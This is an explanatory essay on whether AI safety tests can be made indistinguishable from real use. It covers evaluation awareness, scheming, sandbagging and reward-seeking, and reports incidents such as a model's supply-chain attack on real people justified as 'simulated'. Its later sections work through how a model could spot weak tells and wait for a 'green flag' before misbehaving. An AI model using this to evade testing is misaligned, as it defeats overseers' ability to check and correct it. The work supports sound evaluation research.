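# Can tests of an AI system be made perfectly indistinguishable from its real use?

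## Why tests are meant to look like real use

A language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to write text, including computer code and commands to other programs. Before a company releases a new model, its staff, and often outside organizations, try to find out whether it will do harm. They can't learn much from reading the program, because training produces billions of numbers that no person wrote and that researchers can only partly interpret. So they put the model in various situations and observe what it does.

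A *test*, or evaluation, is an episode that someone stages or selects to learn how a model behaves, with precautions that keep harmful actions from taking effect. *Deployment* is real use, in which the model's actions take effect, as when a patient follows its advice or a bank runs its code.

In the simplest tests, a tester chats with the model as a user might, asks for something it should refuse, and reads the reply. In August 2025, the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI published tests of each other's models. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*, they looked for cooperation with misuse, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), sabotage and self-preservation. In these simulated scenarios, some OpenAI models gave detailed instructions for making drugs and biological weapons, and Anthropic's Claude models sometimes confirmed a user's delusions.

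Realistic tests are harder to build for agents, which are models that work through many steps with tools, opening files, running commands and acting on the results. The tester has to simulate a whole workplace. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes one built by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The model under test is told that it is a research assistant inside Anthropic, a real AI company. Its task might be to produce training data that will make another model less inclined to preserve itself. A second model plays the human colleague and invents the output of every command. Each task leaves room for sabotage, such as deliberately doing the work badly, and a third model and human reviewers check the transcripts for it. They found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models tested. A later round with newer models and 297 scenarios,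 reported in UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, found no spontaneous sabotage either.

### The inference from test to deployment

Researchers test whether a model commits sabotage in a staged workplace so that they can infer whether it would sabotage real work. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) treats this inference as the assumption on which every evaluation rests, and illustrates its simplest version with numbers. Suppose a company gives even odds that its new coding assistant is misaligned, meaning here that it is disposed to plant security holes in the code it writes. Suppose also that a misaligned assistant would do so in a random 1% of tasks, whether or not it is being tested. Its chance of passing 1,000 tests without planting a hole is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about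 0.00004. A clean record therefore shifts the odds of misalignment from 1:1 to less than 1:20,000.

The 1,000 tests provide this much evidence only if the misaligned assistant plants holes in 1% of its tasks during testing as well as in deployment. If it instead plants them in 1% of deployed tasks but never in a test, it is certain to pass, just as an honest assistant would be. A clean record then leaves the odds at 1:1, even after ten times as many tests. If the assistant is misaligned, the company should expect about 100 pieces of vulnerable code over 10,000 deployed tasks.

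Emissions regulators have been misled by cars that could detect a test. In 2006 Volkswagen engineers began designing a diesel engine for stricter American limits on nitrogen oxides, and the company concluded that it could not both meet the limits and attract enough buyers. The official tests ran on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets a stationary car run through a published sequence of speeds. The Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* recounts that the engineers wrote software to recognise those sequences. The software kept the emission controls fully on during a test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States.

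The laboratory measurements were accurate for cars on rollers, but more of them would not have revealed the problem. *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015) notes that neither the manufacturers' routine checks of cars already sold nor spot checks by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had shown it. Researchers at West Virginia University found it by measuring exhaust on the road. The EPA then warned manufacturers in a letter, *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing* (Bunker, 2015), that it might now test any vehicle under conditions that drivers could reasonably meet in normal use.

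A *tell* is anything a system observes that is more likely in a test than in deployment, or the reverse. The EPA (2015) told Congress that one tell for the Volkswagen software was the position of the steering wheel. When exhaust parts later began to fail, the engineers suspected that the cars were spending too long in their clean mode, so in 2014 they made each car start in road mode and switch to clean mode only when it detected a test. A system can therefore cheat by behaving badly until it recognises a test, or by behaving well until it recognises real use. For AI models, recognising a test is called *evaluation awareness*, and recognising real use is called *deployment awareness*. Either can invalidate the inference from a model's behaviour in tests to its behaviour in real use.

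An important difference between the car and a language model is that engineers wrote the car's switch on purpose, but such a switch can also arise without anyone designing it. Kovařík and colleagues recall an experiment with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and evolve. The experimenters wanted to weed out the fast copiers, so they checked copying rates in particular episodes. The organisms evolved to copy slowly in those episodes and fast in all the others.

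### Three reasons a model may behave differently in a test

Safety researchers worry most about the *scheming model*, which has unwanted goals and behaves well when it expects to be checked so that it can pursue those goals later. OpenAI points out in *Detecting and Reducing Scheming in AI Models* that such a model could score perfectly on training against scheming by holding back whenever it expects scrutiny. It might also fail a test deliberately, which is called sandbagging, if a high score would lead its developers to restrict it. As of 2025, Kovařík and colleagues knew of no case in which an AI's deception had defeated a test and serious harm had followed. This is limited reassurance, because a successful schemer would leave little evidence. Souly and colleagues, who found no sabotage in their own tests, acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when it was highly confident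 of escaping detection.

A model can also game a test without a long-term plan, by guessing what the grader will reward. The grader is whatever scores the model's output, whether a person, a program or another model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asked a version of a model from late in its training for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even numbers, and the model answered 4.

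Højmark and colleagues measured this tendency, which they call reward-seeking, by training two copies of the same model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One copy learned that graders reward finishing a task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. With a version from early in the model's training, the two copies behaved much alike. With a late version they behaved differently, and a copy's honesty depended heavily on which behavior it had learned that graders reward. A good score from such a model is weak evidence of what it will do where nobody is grading. The definition of reward-seeking leaves open whether the model wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, so a scheming model can also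 be a reward-seeker, though many reward-seekers need not be schemers.

The remaining reason, which sounds innocent, is that a model may treat an obvious fiction as a fiction. Someone who robs a bank in a video game has revealed almost nothing about how they would behave in a real one. Likewise, if the colleague in a test is plainly made up, so is the harm to the colleague. Playing along with a story may therefore make a model look more dangerous in tests than it is, whereas scheming and grader-guessing make it look safer.

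In tests of its models' skill at breaking into computer systems, Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with an outside partner had left the test environments online, and the models treated real organisations' systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic later counted four such incidents, which could be excused as the result of a false briefing.

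A separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute is harder to excuse. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on, against real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model frequently concluded, for unsound reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. A model's claim that its targets are simulated can evidently be a pretext as well as a sincere belief, so Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning includes that claim.

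A transcript often doesn't show which reason explains a model's behaviour. Kovařík and colleagues reproduce one in which an earlier Claude model reads in a document that a high biology score will block its release. It plans to give some wrong answers, then remarks that this looks like a test of ethical behaviour and submits the right ones. A cautious schemer could have produced that text, but so could a model that had only revised its guess about what would earn a good mark.

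### How training can teach a model to think about its grader

Much of the models' guessing about what graders check probably comes from reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make whatever led to high scores more likely. The wording of a task rarely states everything the grader checks. A programming exercise may ask for a repaired function, while the score comes from checks the model never sees. Attempts that include a good guess about those checks tend to score better, so training strengthens the guessing along with the programming, even if no one intended it to.

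Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight*, a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, studied a part of the training of the company's o3 model that came before any safety training. During that period, the share of safety-test samples in which the model wrote that it might be in a safety test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although none of the training tasks were safety tests. Metagaming, their broader term for reasoning about scoring or oversight that is not part of the scenario, also increased on tests of engineering skill. Longer reasoning does not explain the rise, since metagaming increased in one scenario while the length of the reasoning hardly changed. Training seems to have increased the model's tendency to consider whether it was being tested more than its ability to recognize tests, since it did not become significantly better, when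 asked afterwards, at telling test transcripts from real ones.

Despite this habit, the model's rate of misaligned actions on these tests stayed level or rose, and some of its guesses about what the grader wanted were wrong. During later training, which included safety training, its behavior changed. In a scenario that tempts the model to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7% by the time of release, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya cannot yet tell whether the model learned honesty or learned to keep its thoughts about graders out of its written reasoning.

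Models' behaviour depends at least partly on whether they think they are being tested. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn describes two experiments that his organisation, Apollo Research, ran with OpenAI. A model misbehaved covertly more often when the researchers deleted the passages of its reasoning in which it recognised a test, and less often when they inserted such passages into reasoning that had lacked them.

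### The turn to realism

If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the natural remedy is to remove anything that reveals the test. Hobbhahn says that building a test now includes a phase for convincing the model that it is not being tested. Even a true detail can give a test away if the model believes it is false. OpenAI's o4-mini, for example, was convinced that the next model had to be GPT-5 and would not accept that a successor called o4 or o5 existed, so the testers had to rewrite their scenario around its mistake.

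Souly and colleagues started with Petri, an openly available tool in which one model simulates the environment another model is tested in. Without further guidance, the simulating model invented suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake results. So the researchers studied the traffic of Claude Code, a real coding assistant, and copied its tools and its pattern of requests. On ordinary programming tasks, the tested models could then hardly tell the imitation from the institute's own real use of the assistant, but they still judged the sabotage scenarios to be more test-like.

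Training models to behave the same way whether or not they suspect a test would not remove the need for realistic tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic asks for this consistency in Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. The post also cites Anthropic's finding that in 43% of audit transcripts, Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice. Consistency would be valuable, but to check for it, a tester must compare how a model behaves in tests with how it behaves when it believes nobody is testing, and the tester needs a realistic test to create that belief safely.

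Souly and colleagues distinguish two sources of suspicion. One is the environment, such as a clumsy tool or an implausible colleague, which patient work can evidently improve. The other is the task. Testers most want to know what a model would do with a chance to cause serious harm, but developers are probably not yet giving models many such chances in real use, so a model has reason to suspect a test when it is offered one. The emissions researchers could drive on an actual road, because a little extra exhaust during a study hurts hardly anyone. AI testers mostly can't do the equivalent, because the harm could be serious. People disagree about whether better engineering could close the remaining gap between test and deployment, or whether some of it would remain however much work testers did.

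## What "indistinguishable" can mean

Whether better engineering could close the gap between tests and deployment depends on what would count as closing it. *Deployment Awareness*, an essay on the limits of testing, offers a simple model for settling this. Each episode has a hidden situation, which is everything true of it, including who sent the request, whether the bank at the other end exists, and whether a command will really move money. The AI sees only the observation, which is what reaches it through its interface, such as a prompt, some files and the output of its commands. Different situations can produce the same observation, and when they do, the AI cannot tell which one it is in.

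A tester chooses the situations in tests, and the world supplies those in deployment, both partly at random. Each process makes some observations more common than others, so each has a probability distribution over the same set of possible observations. A test produces observation o with probability T(o), and deployment produces it with probability D(o). *Perfect indistinguishability* means that T(o) = D(o) for every possible o.

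A test can be indistinguishable from real use even if the underlying situations differ, as long as the AI's observations match. An invented bank will do as well as a real one if its messages are the same. But the observations must also occur equally often in tests and in real use. If requests to destroy records make up a third of all tests but only one in 100,000 real jobs, even a perfect copy of a real request is evidence that the AI is being tested.

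A test can also meet the definition if the model sometimes suspects it is being tested, because models sometimes reason about graders in real use too. In the OpenAI post on metagaming, Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed such reasoning in about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ordinary ChatGPT traffic. A tester should therefore aim to match the level of suspicion found in deployment. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compares suspicion in simulated and real deployments of OpenAI's GPT-5.2. On three measures, the simulated rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real traffic.

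### Measuring the distance

Few tests will match deployment perfectly, so it helps to measure how far they fall short. The standard measure is *total variation distance*, or TV. *Topics and Techniques in Distribution Testing* (Canonne, 2023) defines it as the largest difference, across all sets of observations, between the probability that a test produces an observation in the set and the probability that deployment does. TV is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no observation in common. It also equals half the sum of the absolute differences between T(o) and D(o) over all observations o.

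Take an imaginary coding assistant that can see nothing except what kind of job it has.

| Kind of job | Share of tests | Share of deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing a fault | 60% | 78% |
| Reviewing security | 30% | 2% |
| Solving a textbook puzzle | 10% | 0% |
| Moving an old archive | 0% | 20% |

The gaps are 18, 28, 10 and 20 percentage points. They add up to 76 points, and TV is half of that, or 0.38. The collection of security reviews and puzzles gives the same figure, because it makes up 40% of tests and 2% of deployment.

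TV also measures how well someone can guess which of two distributions a result came from. *Lecture 11*, a set of university notes on probability distributions, describes a game in which Alice secretly tosses a fair coin to decide which of two distributions to draw from. She shows Bob the result of the draw, and he guesses how the coin fell. Bob knows both distributions, so his best strategy is to choose the one that makes the result more probable, and he wins with probability 1/2 + TV/2. If the coding assistant takes Bob's place, and tests and deployment are equally likely, it should guess "test" when it sees a security review or a puzzle and "deployment" otherwise. It will be right in 40% of tests and 98% of deployments, an average of 69%, which is 1/2 + 0.38/2.

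Greater intelligence can't overcome this limit. Canonne records a basic fact about TV, the data processing inequality: no calculation on the observations can increase the distance between them. If TV is zero, even the most capable model imaginable can do no better than a coin flip. The same inequality means that testers who compare only summaries can miss large differences. How often a model voices suspicion depends on how it processes what it observed, so two rates of suspicion can agree closely while the observations behind them remain far apart. The figures for GPT-5.2 are encouraging, but they can't establish that its simulated deployments were close to real ones in TV.

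A low TV can also mislead because it averages over everything the model might see. Suppose TV is 0.001, so the best guesser is right 50.05% of the time. The whole difference may come from observations that occur in one in a thousand real episodes and never in tests. Over a million real episodes, the model would then meet about a thousand in which it could be certain that it is not in a test.

### Observers with limited ability and knowledge

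Bob has unlimited computing power and knows both distributions exactly, which no real model does. Cryptographers have a weaker definition for observers of limited ability, which came from the study of pseudorandomness, or how to generate strings that only look random. Two distributions are *computationally indistinguishable* if no efficient algorithm can tell them apart with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. An efficient algorithm's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, and a negligible advantage shrinks faster than one over any such power. Distributions with a TV close to 1 can still meet this standard. For AI tests, the natural counterpart is indistinguishability to a particular model with a particular amount of time to think.

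Testers have a better chance of reaching that standard, but they can't rely on it as much as cryptographers can. A cryptographer can tie the guarantee to a mathematical problem that many able people have failed to solve. A tester who has built a fake office knows only that the models tested so far have failed to recognise it as fake, and the next one may succeed. Kovařík and colleagues describe this as a balance between offence and defence. More capable AI will help testers write convincing scenarios, but it will also be better at telling fiction from reality. They think building a test that the tested model can't recognise might be simple, prohibitively difficult or something in between, depending on which ability grows faster.

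A model's ability to recognize a test depends as much on its information as on its reasoning. Souly and colleagues note that a dangerous opportunity gives a model reason to suspect a test only if it has enough information about where it is likely to be deployed.

Published tests are another case. Imagine a benchmark, a fixed and reusable set of test questions, made from 1,000 real conversations. Every question looks natural, but those exact texts appear far more often in tests than in real use, so T and D are far apart from the start. The model misses the difference only because it doesn't know which texts are in the benchmark. Kovařík and colleagues point out that developers train models on a large part of the internet, so a model may come to recognise a benchmark because it has read it. The test is then useless, even though its text hasn't changed. False beliefs can also make a model see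 signs of a test where there are none, as when o4-mini took a true detail about its successors for a mistake.

### What one observation does to a belief

A model need not settle for a flat guess. It can hold a degree of belief, and Bayes' rule describes how an observation should change it. In the form that uses odds, the rule is:

odds of a test after seeing o = odds of a test before × T(o)/D(o)

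The fraction T(o)/D(o) is the *likelihood ratio*, the number of times more probable the observation is in a test than in deployment. Suppose the coding assistant knows that one episode in 100 is a test, so the odds of a test are 1:99. It is then asked to do a security review. The likelihood ratio is 30% divided by 2%, or 15, which raises the odds to 15:99, a probability of about 13%. If tests and deployment were equally common, the same job would raise the odds to 15:1, or 94%.

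If tests are perfectly indistinguishable from deployment, every likelihood ratio is 1, so the model's prior odds of being in a test don't change. A model that correctly estimates that 99% of its episodes are real will assign a 99% probability to being in deployment, even during a test. In deployment, the probability it assigns to being tested depends on how common tests are, which making them more realistic can't change.

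### Giveaways that run in one direction

In two rows of the table, the assistant can be certain whether the episode is a test. A puzzle proves that it is a test, because puzzles never turn up in deployment, and an old archive proves that it is real, because old archives never turn up in tests. *Deployment Awareness* defines its terms by this kind of certainty. A model has evaluation awareness when some tests produce observations that never arise in deployment, and deployment awareness when some real situations produce observations that never arise in tests. Most people use the words more loosely and would include a model that is almost sure.

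Each kind of awareness can occur without the other. If the tester replaces the puzzles with ordinary repairs, the assistant can never be certain that it is in a test, but it can still be certain that it is in deployment whenever it sees an archive. If the tester keeps the puzzles and the company stops accepting archive jobs, the assistant can recognize some tests with certainty but can never be certain that a job is real. Kovařík and colleagues include this independence in a small mathematical model. On each input, the AI either sees nothing informative or finds a "smoking gun", something that could appear only in the setting the AI is in. They set the chance of a smoking gun separately for tests and deployment, and either chance can be zero.

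Weaker evidence is less one-sided. Suppose 90% of real inputs contain proof that they are real, while tests never contain proof of anything. An input without proof then occurs in every test but in only 10% of deployment, so it has a likelihood ratio of 10 in favour of a test. Kovařík and colleagues use this effect, in which the absence of evidence is itself evidence, to show that a strategic model's best policy can depend on both chances at once. The effect is general because each distribution has to add up to 100%, so if some observations are rarer in tests than in deployment, others must be more common.

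A single measure of how well a model tells tests from deployment doesn't show whether the model is recognizing tests or recognizing deployment. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), for example, defines evaluation awareness as the capability to distinguish evaluation from deployment, which covers both. If 10% of tests are recognizable as tests and the rest match deployment exactly, the best guesser is right 55% of the time. The figure is the same if 10% of deployments are recognizable as real use and the rest match the tests, but the tester's position is much worse. Testers can discard a recognizable test, but when real use is recognizable, they have to reproduce the features that reveal it or keep the deployed model from seeing them.

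A weaker condition than perfect indistinguishability concerns only deployment awareness. In *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) consider an AI that receives one of a finite number of signals about whether it is in testing or deployment. The signals have *full support in testing* if, for some fixed ε > 0, every signal has a probability above ε in every test, whatever happened earlier and however many tests the tester runs. Any signal the AI can receive in deployment could therefore also appear in a test.

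Without the fixed minimum, a signal could be possible in every test and still appear only once on average, even in an endless series. This would happen if its probability were 1/2 in the first test, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third, and so on. With a minimum of one in 1,000, 10,000 tests will produce the signal at least ten times on average.

Full support allows tests to contain giveaways, and the frequencies of signals may differ widely from those in deployment. In the table, only the archive row violates the condition. If the tester turned 1% of the tests into archive jobs, the condition would hold, although an archive would still be 20 times as likely in deployment. The minimum probability, ε, also limits how sure the AI can become that it is in deployment. Since no probability exceeds 1, no signal can multiply the odds of deployment by more than 1/ε. Chen and colleagues prove that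 full support is enough for some of what a tester wants.

For a language model, however, this condition is harder to meet than it looks. If every signal has a probability above 1%, there must be fewer than 100 signals, because otherwise the total would exceed 100%. A model that reads whole documents receives far more distinct observations than that, most of them only once. So full support can hold only if the model in effect sorts its observations into a modest number of classes, and every class that occurs in deployment also occurs in tests. If the model could recognise even one real document as unlike anything a tester would produce, that document would belong to a class that never occurs in tests, and the condition would fail.

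### One decision, one episode, a whole deployment

So far an observation has meant what the model sees in one episode, but the answer can change when the observer looks at a shorter or longer stretch. *A game of quantum advantage* (2020), a paper about verifying quantum computers, notes that with several samples the relevant distance is between the joint distributions of all the samples. Canonne adds that there is no neat formula for calculating the TV of many samples from the TV of one. The TV can grow a great deal as the number of samples increases.

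Suppose that an event happens independently in 51% of the steps in tests and 50% of the steps in deployment. After one step, TV is 0.01 and the best guesser is right 50.5% of the time. After 10,000 steps, the guesser will have counted about 5,100 events in a test or 5,000 in deployment, give or take 50, and will be right about 84% of the time. *Lecture 11* gives the general rule that the number of tosses needed to detect a coin's bias grows with the inverse square of the bias. If the difference between tests and deployment is halved, the model therefore needs four times as many steps to detect it.

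A model can recognize deployment much sooner from an event that never occurs in tests, because seeing it once is enough. If the event happens in 1% of deployed steps, the model has a 95% chance of seeing it within 300 steps. Halving the frequency here only doubles the number of steps needed.

An early decision may therefore look the same in a test and in deployment even though the whole episode does not. Real steps are not independent, and a clue repeated 10,000 times may provide no more evidence than a clue seen once, so these figures overstate how fast evidence builds up in practice. But if a deployment runs for months and no test lasts longer than a day, its length alone eventually shows that it is not a test.

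Memory determines how much of this evidence the AI can use. If it starts every episode afresh, it can draw only on the current one. In Chen and colleagues' model, making tests fully indistinguishable from the real task requires identical copies of the AI, with identical memories, facing episodes that appear identical. An AI that keeps notes from one job to the next doesn't meet this requirement, since a record of having finished its tests would be evidence that the current job is real.

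The meaning also depends on which decisions the tester has in mind. Tests can be hard to tell from real use on average across all of a model's work, while those involving the few decisions that could do serious harm stand out, as the sabotage scenarios did in the tests by Souly and colleagues.

### Three meanings of "in principle"

Someone who says tests could in principle be indistinguishable from deployment may mean that the idea involves no contradiction, that the laws of nature allow it, or that somebody could have the resources to do it.

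Perfect indistinguishability is logically possible. Suppose a model decides whether photographs show a cat and never learns what happens next. If a tester draws photographs at random from the same stream as the real ones, the test is perfectly indistinguishable from real use. Kovařík and colleagues observe that a company can approach this goal by making its tests fully realistic or by limiting what reaches the deployed model until it matches the tests. The idea would be contradictory only if the model could observe an infallible sign of real harm, because a test by definition keeps harmful actions from taking effect and so could not contain such a sign.

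A perfectly indistinguishable test is physically possible if someone could produce the right observations without producing the real thing. For example, a model that controls a national power grid sees meter readings, and a computer can generate any list of readings. But the readings must occur as often as they would in real use and respond correctly to every command, so the tester needs a simulation of the grid, its weather and its customers that is accurate wherever the meters could reveal a difference. No known law of nature rules out such a simulation.

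Nobody is likely to pay for a simulation that detailed, though. With a realistic budget, a company would have to use a cruder simulation or give the controller fewer readings, which would make the controller less useful. To make its tests indistinguishable from real use, the company may therefore have to give up some of the deployed model's usefulness as well as pay for the tests. Kovařík and colleagues consider it reasonable to believe that companies will always be able to make their tests indistinguishable from reality, but they regard this belief as speculation about how future methods will fare against future models.

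Evidence about one sense of "indistinguishable" is often weak evidence about another. The cat photographs don't show that a company can build an indistinguishable test of a general-purpose agent before a release next month. If its testers fail in that time, they learn something about their methods and budget, but not that the task is impossible.

### Is the line between tests and deployment the right one?

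All these definitions divide episodes into two kinds, and some researchers think the division is in the wrong place. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, objects to a closely related division that discussions of scheming often assume, between a training phase, when humans control the model and can still alter its goals, and a later deployment phase, when it is free. A model might escape human control during training or during an evaluation before release. Release to users doesn't remove the threat of alteration either, because the developer may keep monitoring the model's conversations, scoring them and using them to update it. Carlsmith thinks the distinction that matters is whether the model can escape both human control and the threat of having its goals changed, and can reliably recognise an opportunity to do so.

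Bronson Schoen, one of the two researchers behind the OpenAI post, extends the objection to evaluations. In the post, Schoen and Nitishinskaya argue that testing and real use increasingly overlap in practice. Developers monitor models in real use, build evaluations from records of real work and let some evaluations touch the outside world. The models' reasoning often ignores the distinction too. In one scenario, the instructions forbade the use of code, and the model considered running some anyway in a part of its output that it took to be private. It reasoned about whether anyone could know, concluded that they could see the code run, and decided to obey, all without needing to work out whether it was in a test.

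Schoen and Nitishinskaya also ran an experiment in which they altered the internal activity of two versions of o3 along directions meant to represent the contrast between evaluation and deployment. The models then behaved better on some tests and worse on others, and in some cases pushing in either direction removed the misbehaviour. The researchers take these inconsistent results as support for their view that "eval vs deployment" is the wrong concept, at least for this model. The support is modest, because the results would also be inconsistent if the model had the concept but the directions captured it badly.

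Schoen's practical worry is false confidence. Researchers might work hard to show that a model can't tell whether it is deployed, but miss a narrower fact that it can recognise. In Schoen's example, a model knows that an earlier model is present at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, and infers that a copy of itself will probably run there too. If its aims depended on being there, its general uncertainty about deployment would be no protection.

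*Deployment Awareness* accepts much of this. It argues that a strategic AI should care about whether an action could backfire, for instance through retraining or a loss of privileges, and how much the action would advance the AI's goals if it succeeded. The risk is usually high in a test, with nothing to gain, while deployment usually offers a possible gain at low risk, so the essay keeps the simpler labels "test" and "deployment". It admits exceptions, since developers may monitor and retrain a deployed model, a trial on live users is a test with real effects, and a model that recommends films has far fewer opportunities than one that works in the Pentagon.

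In an exchange with Schoen, Vojtěch Kovařík, who drafted the essay, agreed that nobody should feel safe because they checked a model for a list of separate kinds of awareness and found none. But the term "evaluation awareness" is already widely used, and Kovařík feared that people who know only that term think of a model that recognizes tests and overlook one that waits until it is sure it is in real use. He argued that adding the term "deployment awareness" takes little effort and corrects this oversight. Schoen accepted that argument.

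The mathematics works for any two classes of episode, so it doesn't depend on how this dispute is settled. T can describe the episodes in which humans would catch and correct a harmful action, and D those in which they would not. The definitions of TV, the likelihood ratio and full support stay the same, but some episodes move from one class to the other. Closely monitored deployment now counts as testing. Anthropic's hacking exercises that accidentally reached real systems may count as deployment, even though their designers meant them as tests. Defining a test by whether harmful actions take effect, rather than by the stage of development, already answers part of Carlsmith's objection. It doesn't account for monitoring, since a deployed model's action can take effect and still lead to its retraining. If a model cares about being caught, testers most need to reproduce the observations it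 would receive in unmonitored real use.

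## The argument that one tell is enough

To reproduce those observations, a tester has to build a convincing situation, while the model only has to find something wrong with it. Some researchers think this difference puts the tester at a hopeless disadvantage. The argument goes like this:

1. The tester must match every detail of real use that the model might observe.
2. Those details must agree with each other and with everything the model already knows.
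3. The model needs only one discrepancy, or several weak ones that point the same way.
4. More capable models find more discrepancies.

It follows that a sufficiently capable model will recognise any test.

*If This Were a Test, How Much Would It Cost?*, an essay in the same series as *Deployment Awareness*, makes the boldest claim, that the AI needs to find just one inconsistency. Vojtěch Kovařík weakened this claim in a later version of the essay, where the AI has to find a handful of oddities that are implausible in combination. The weaker claim is easier to defend, because a model can become nearly certain that it is in a test without finding any one detail that gives the test away.

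### How weak tells add up

Suppose a model can observe 200 yes-or-no details in every episode. Each detail is present in 55% of tests and 45% of real episodes, independently of the others. A detail that is present multiplies the odds that the episode is a test by 55/45, or about 1.22, and a detail that is absent divides them by the same number, so a single detail is too weak to support a conclusion.

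A typical test has 110 of the details and lacks the other 90. The 90 divisions cancel 90 of the multiplications, which leaves 20, and 55/45 to the power of 20 is about 55, so the details together shift the odds by about 55 to 1 towards a test. In a typical real episode the numbers are reversed, and the odds shift equally far towards deployment. The shift varies a good deal between episodes, and roughly one test in six has 103 details or fewer, which shifts the odds towards a test by about 3 to 1 at most. Still, if tests and deployment are equally common, a model that guesses "test" whenever more than half the details are present will be right about 92% of the time. With 400 details, the typical shift would be about 3,000 to 1.

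A tester who knew about these details could repair them one at a time, by including each in 45% of tests. Inconsistencies are harder to repair because they lie in how details fit together. A scene with 100 facts has 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs of facts that could conflict, and a scene with 200 facts has 19,900. Three facts can also conflict when no two of them do, as when a company's revenue, costs and profit each look plausible but don't add up. If every pair had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of conflicting, a scene with 50 facts would be free of conflicting pairs 29% of the time, and a scene with 100 facts less than 1% of the time. Vojta compares the tester to a novelist, who has to keep track of everything while the reader needs to spot only one hole in the plot. The AI, which is in the reader's position, may also be cleverer than the tester.

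Inconsistencies can ruin a test even if the model isn't deceptive. *Deployment Awareness* gives the example of a geopolitics expert asked to advise on an invented crisis in which the trade figures don't add up. No possible world fits the description, so the advice depends on which errors the expert chooses to overlook.

### Asking what a fake would cost

A model can recognize real use without looking for flaws if it can infer that nobody would have paid for so good a fake. In the cost essay, the model estimates what its situation would have cost to stage and whether any likely tester would spend that much. A tester needs only about a minute to type a message offering the model control of a nuclear arsenal, so the model should assume that such an offer is a test. Running a published benchmark might cost a few hundred dollars. At the other extreme, a model that helps an AI company develop its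 next model may work with many research notes, experiments and colleagues that are all consistent with one another, and an outsider would have to invent all of them.

Cost limits how often testers can stage a kind of situation. Suppose a situation arises in one real episode in 10,000, but testers can afford to stage it in only one test in 10 million. Encountering it then multiplies the odds that the system is in real use by 1,000, even if every staged copy is flawless.

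Vojta conjectures that the situations with the highest stakes are also the hardest to fake. Important tasks, such as running a company, require a lot of real information, which is hard to invent. A model doing a simple task would have to search for evidence of whether it is being tested, and testers might notice, but on a hard task it would come across that evidence while doing the work. A model can also expect to be given such tasks eventually, since companies develop powerful AI in order to use it.

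The conjecture holds only if the cost of a convincing fake grows faster than the tester's budget as the stakes rise, because testers will also spend more to learn about situations that could end in disaster. Vojta acknowledges that there is no formal proof of this, and that a proof would need a rigorous measure of a task's complexity and of how the cost of testing grows with it. The cost also depends on who is testing, since an AI company already owns the notes and experiments that an outsider would have to invent. A model that sees this material can infer that any tester must be working with the company, but it can't rule out that it is being tested.

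Some experimental evidence fits the conjecture. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave a judge model one test transcript and one real transcript and asked which was more realistic. Their "realism win rate" is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the test, so a judge that could only guess would produce a rate of 50%. In ordinary debugging tasks, using real instructions, tools and code raised the win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%. In a scenario where the tested model had a chance to prevent its own shutdown, the win rate stayed near zero even with these materials. Rewriting the scenario in more detail raised it to 15%, and adding the real materials then raised it to 19.3%. But the judge also tended to distrust real conversations when they were harmful or strange, so these results don't show that the shutdown scenario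 was a worse imitation of real use.

### Behaving well until sure

The argument is about recognising deployment, which is more useful to a scheming model than recognising tests. A model that misbehaves unless it recognises a test will, even if it recognises 99% of tests, still misbehave in about ten out of 1,000, and one of those may be enough to stop its release.

Suppose a model behaves well unless it is sure that it is in deployment, and it is sure in only 1% of real episodes and never in a test. It will pass every test, however many are run, without recognising any of them as a test. Over a million real episodes, it will be sure that it is in deployment about 10,000 times. Kovařík and colleagues describe such a model as waiting for a "green flag".

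Weak tells can be enough for this policy. In the example with 200 details, suppose the model treats an episode as real only if at most 80 of the details are present. That happens in about 9% of real episodes but only about one test in 70,000, so the model has a more than 98% chance of getting through 1,000 tests without treating any of them as real.

The policy requires the model to understand that tests come first and that real episodes it can recognise will follow. Those episodes must also offer something the model wants. It gains nothing, for example, from being certain that a request for a soup recipe is genuine. If certainty and opportunity were unrelated, a model that was rarely certain would seldom be certain when it had an opportunity. The conjecture about cost implies that the two tend to occur together.

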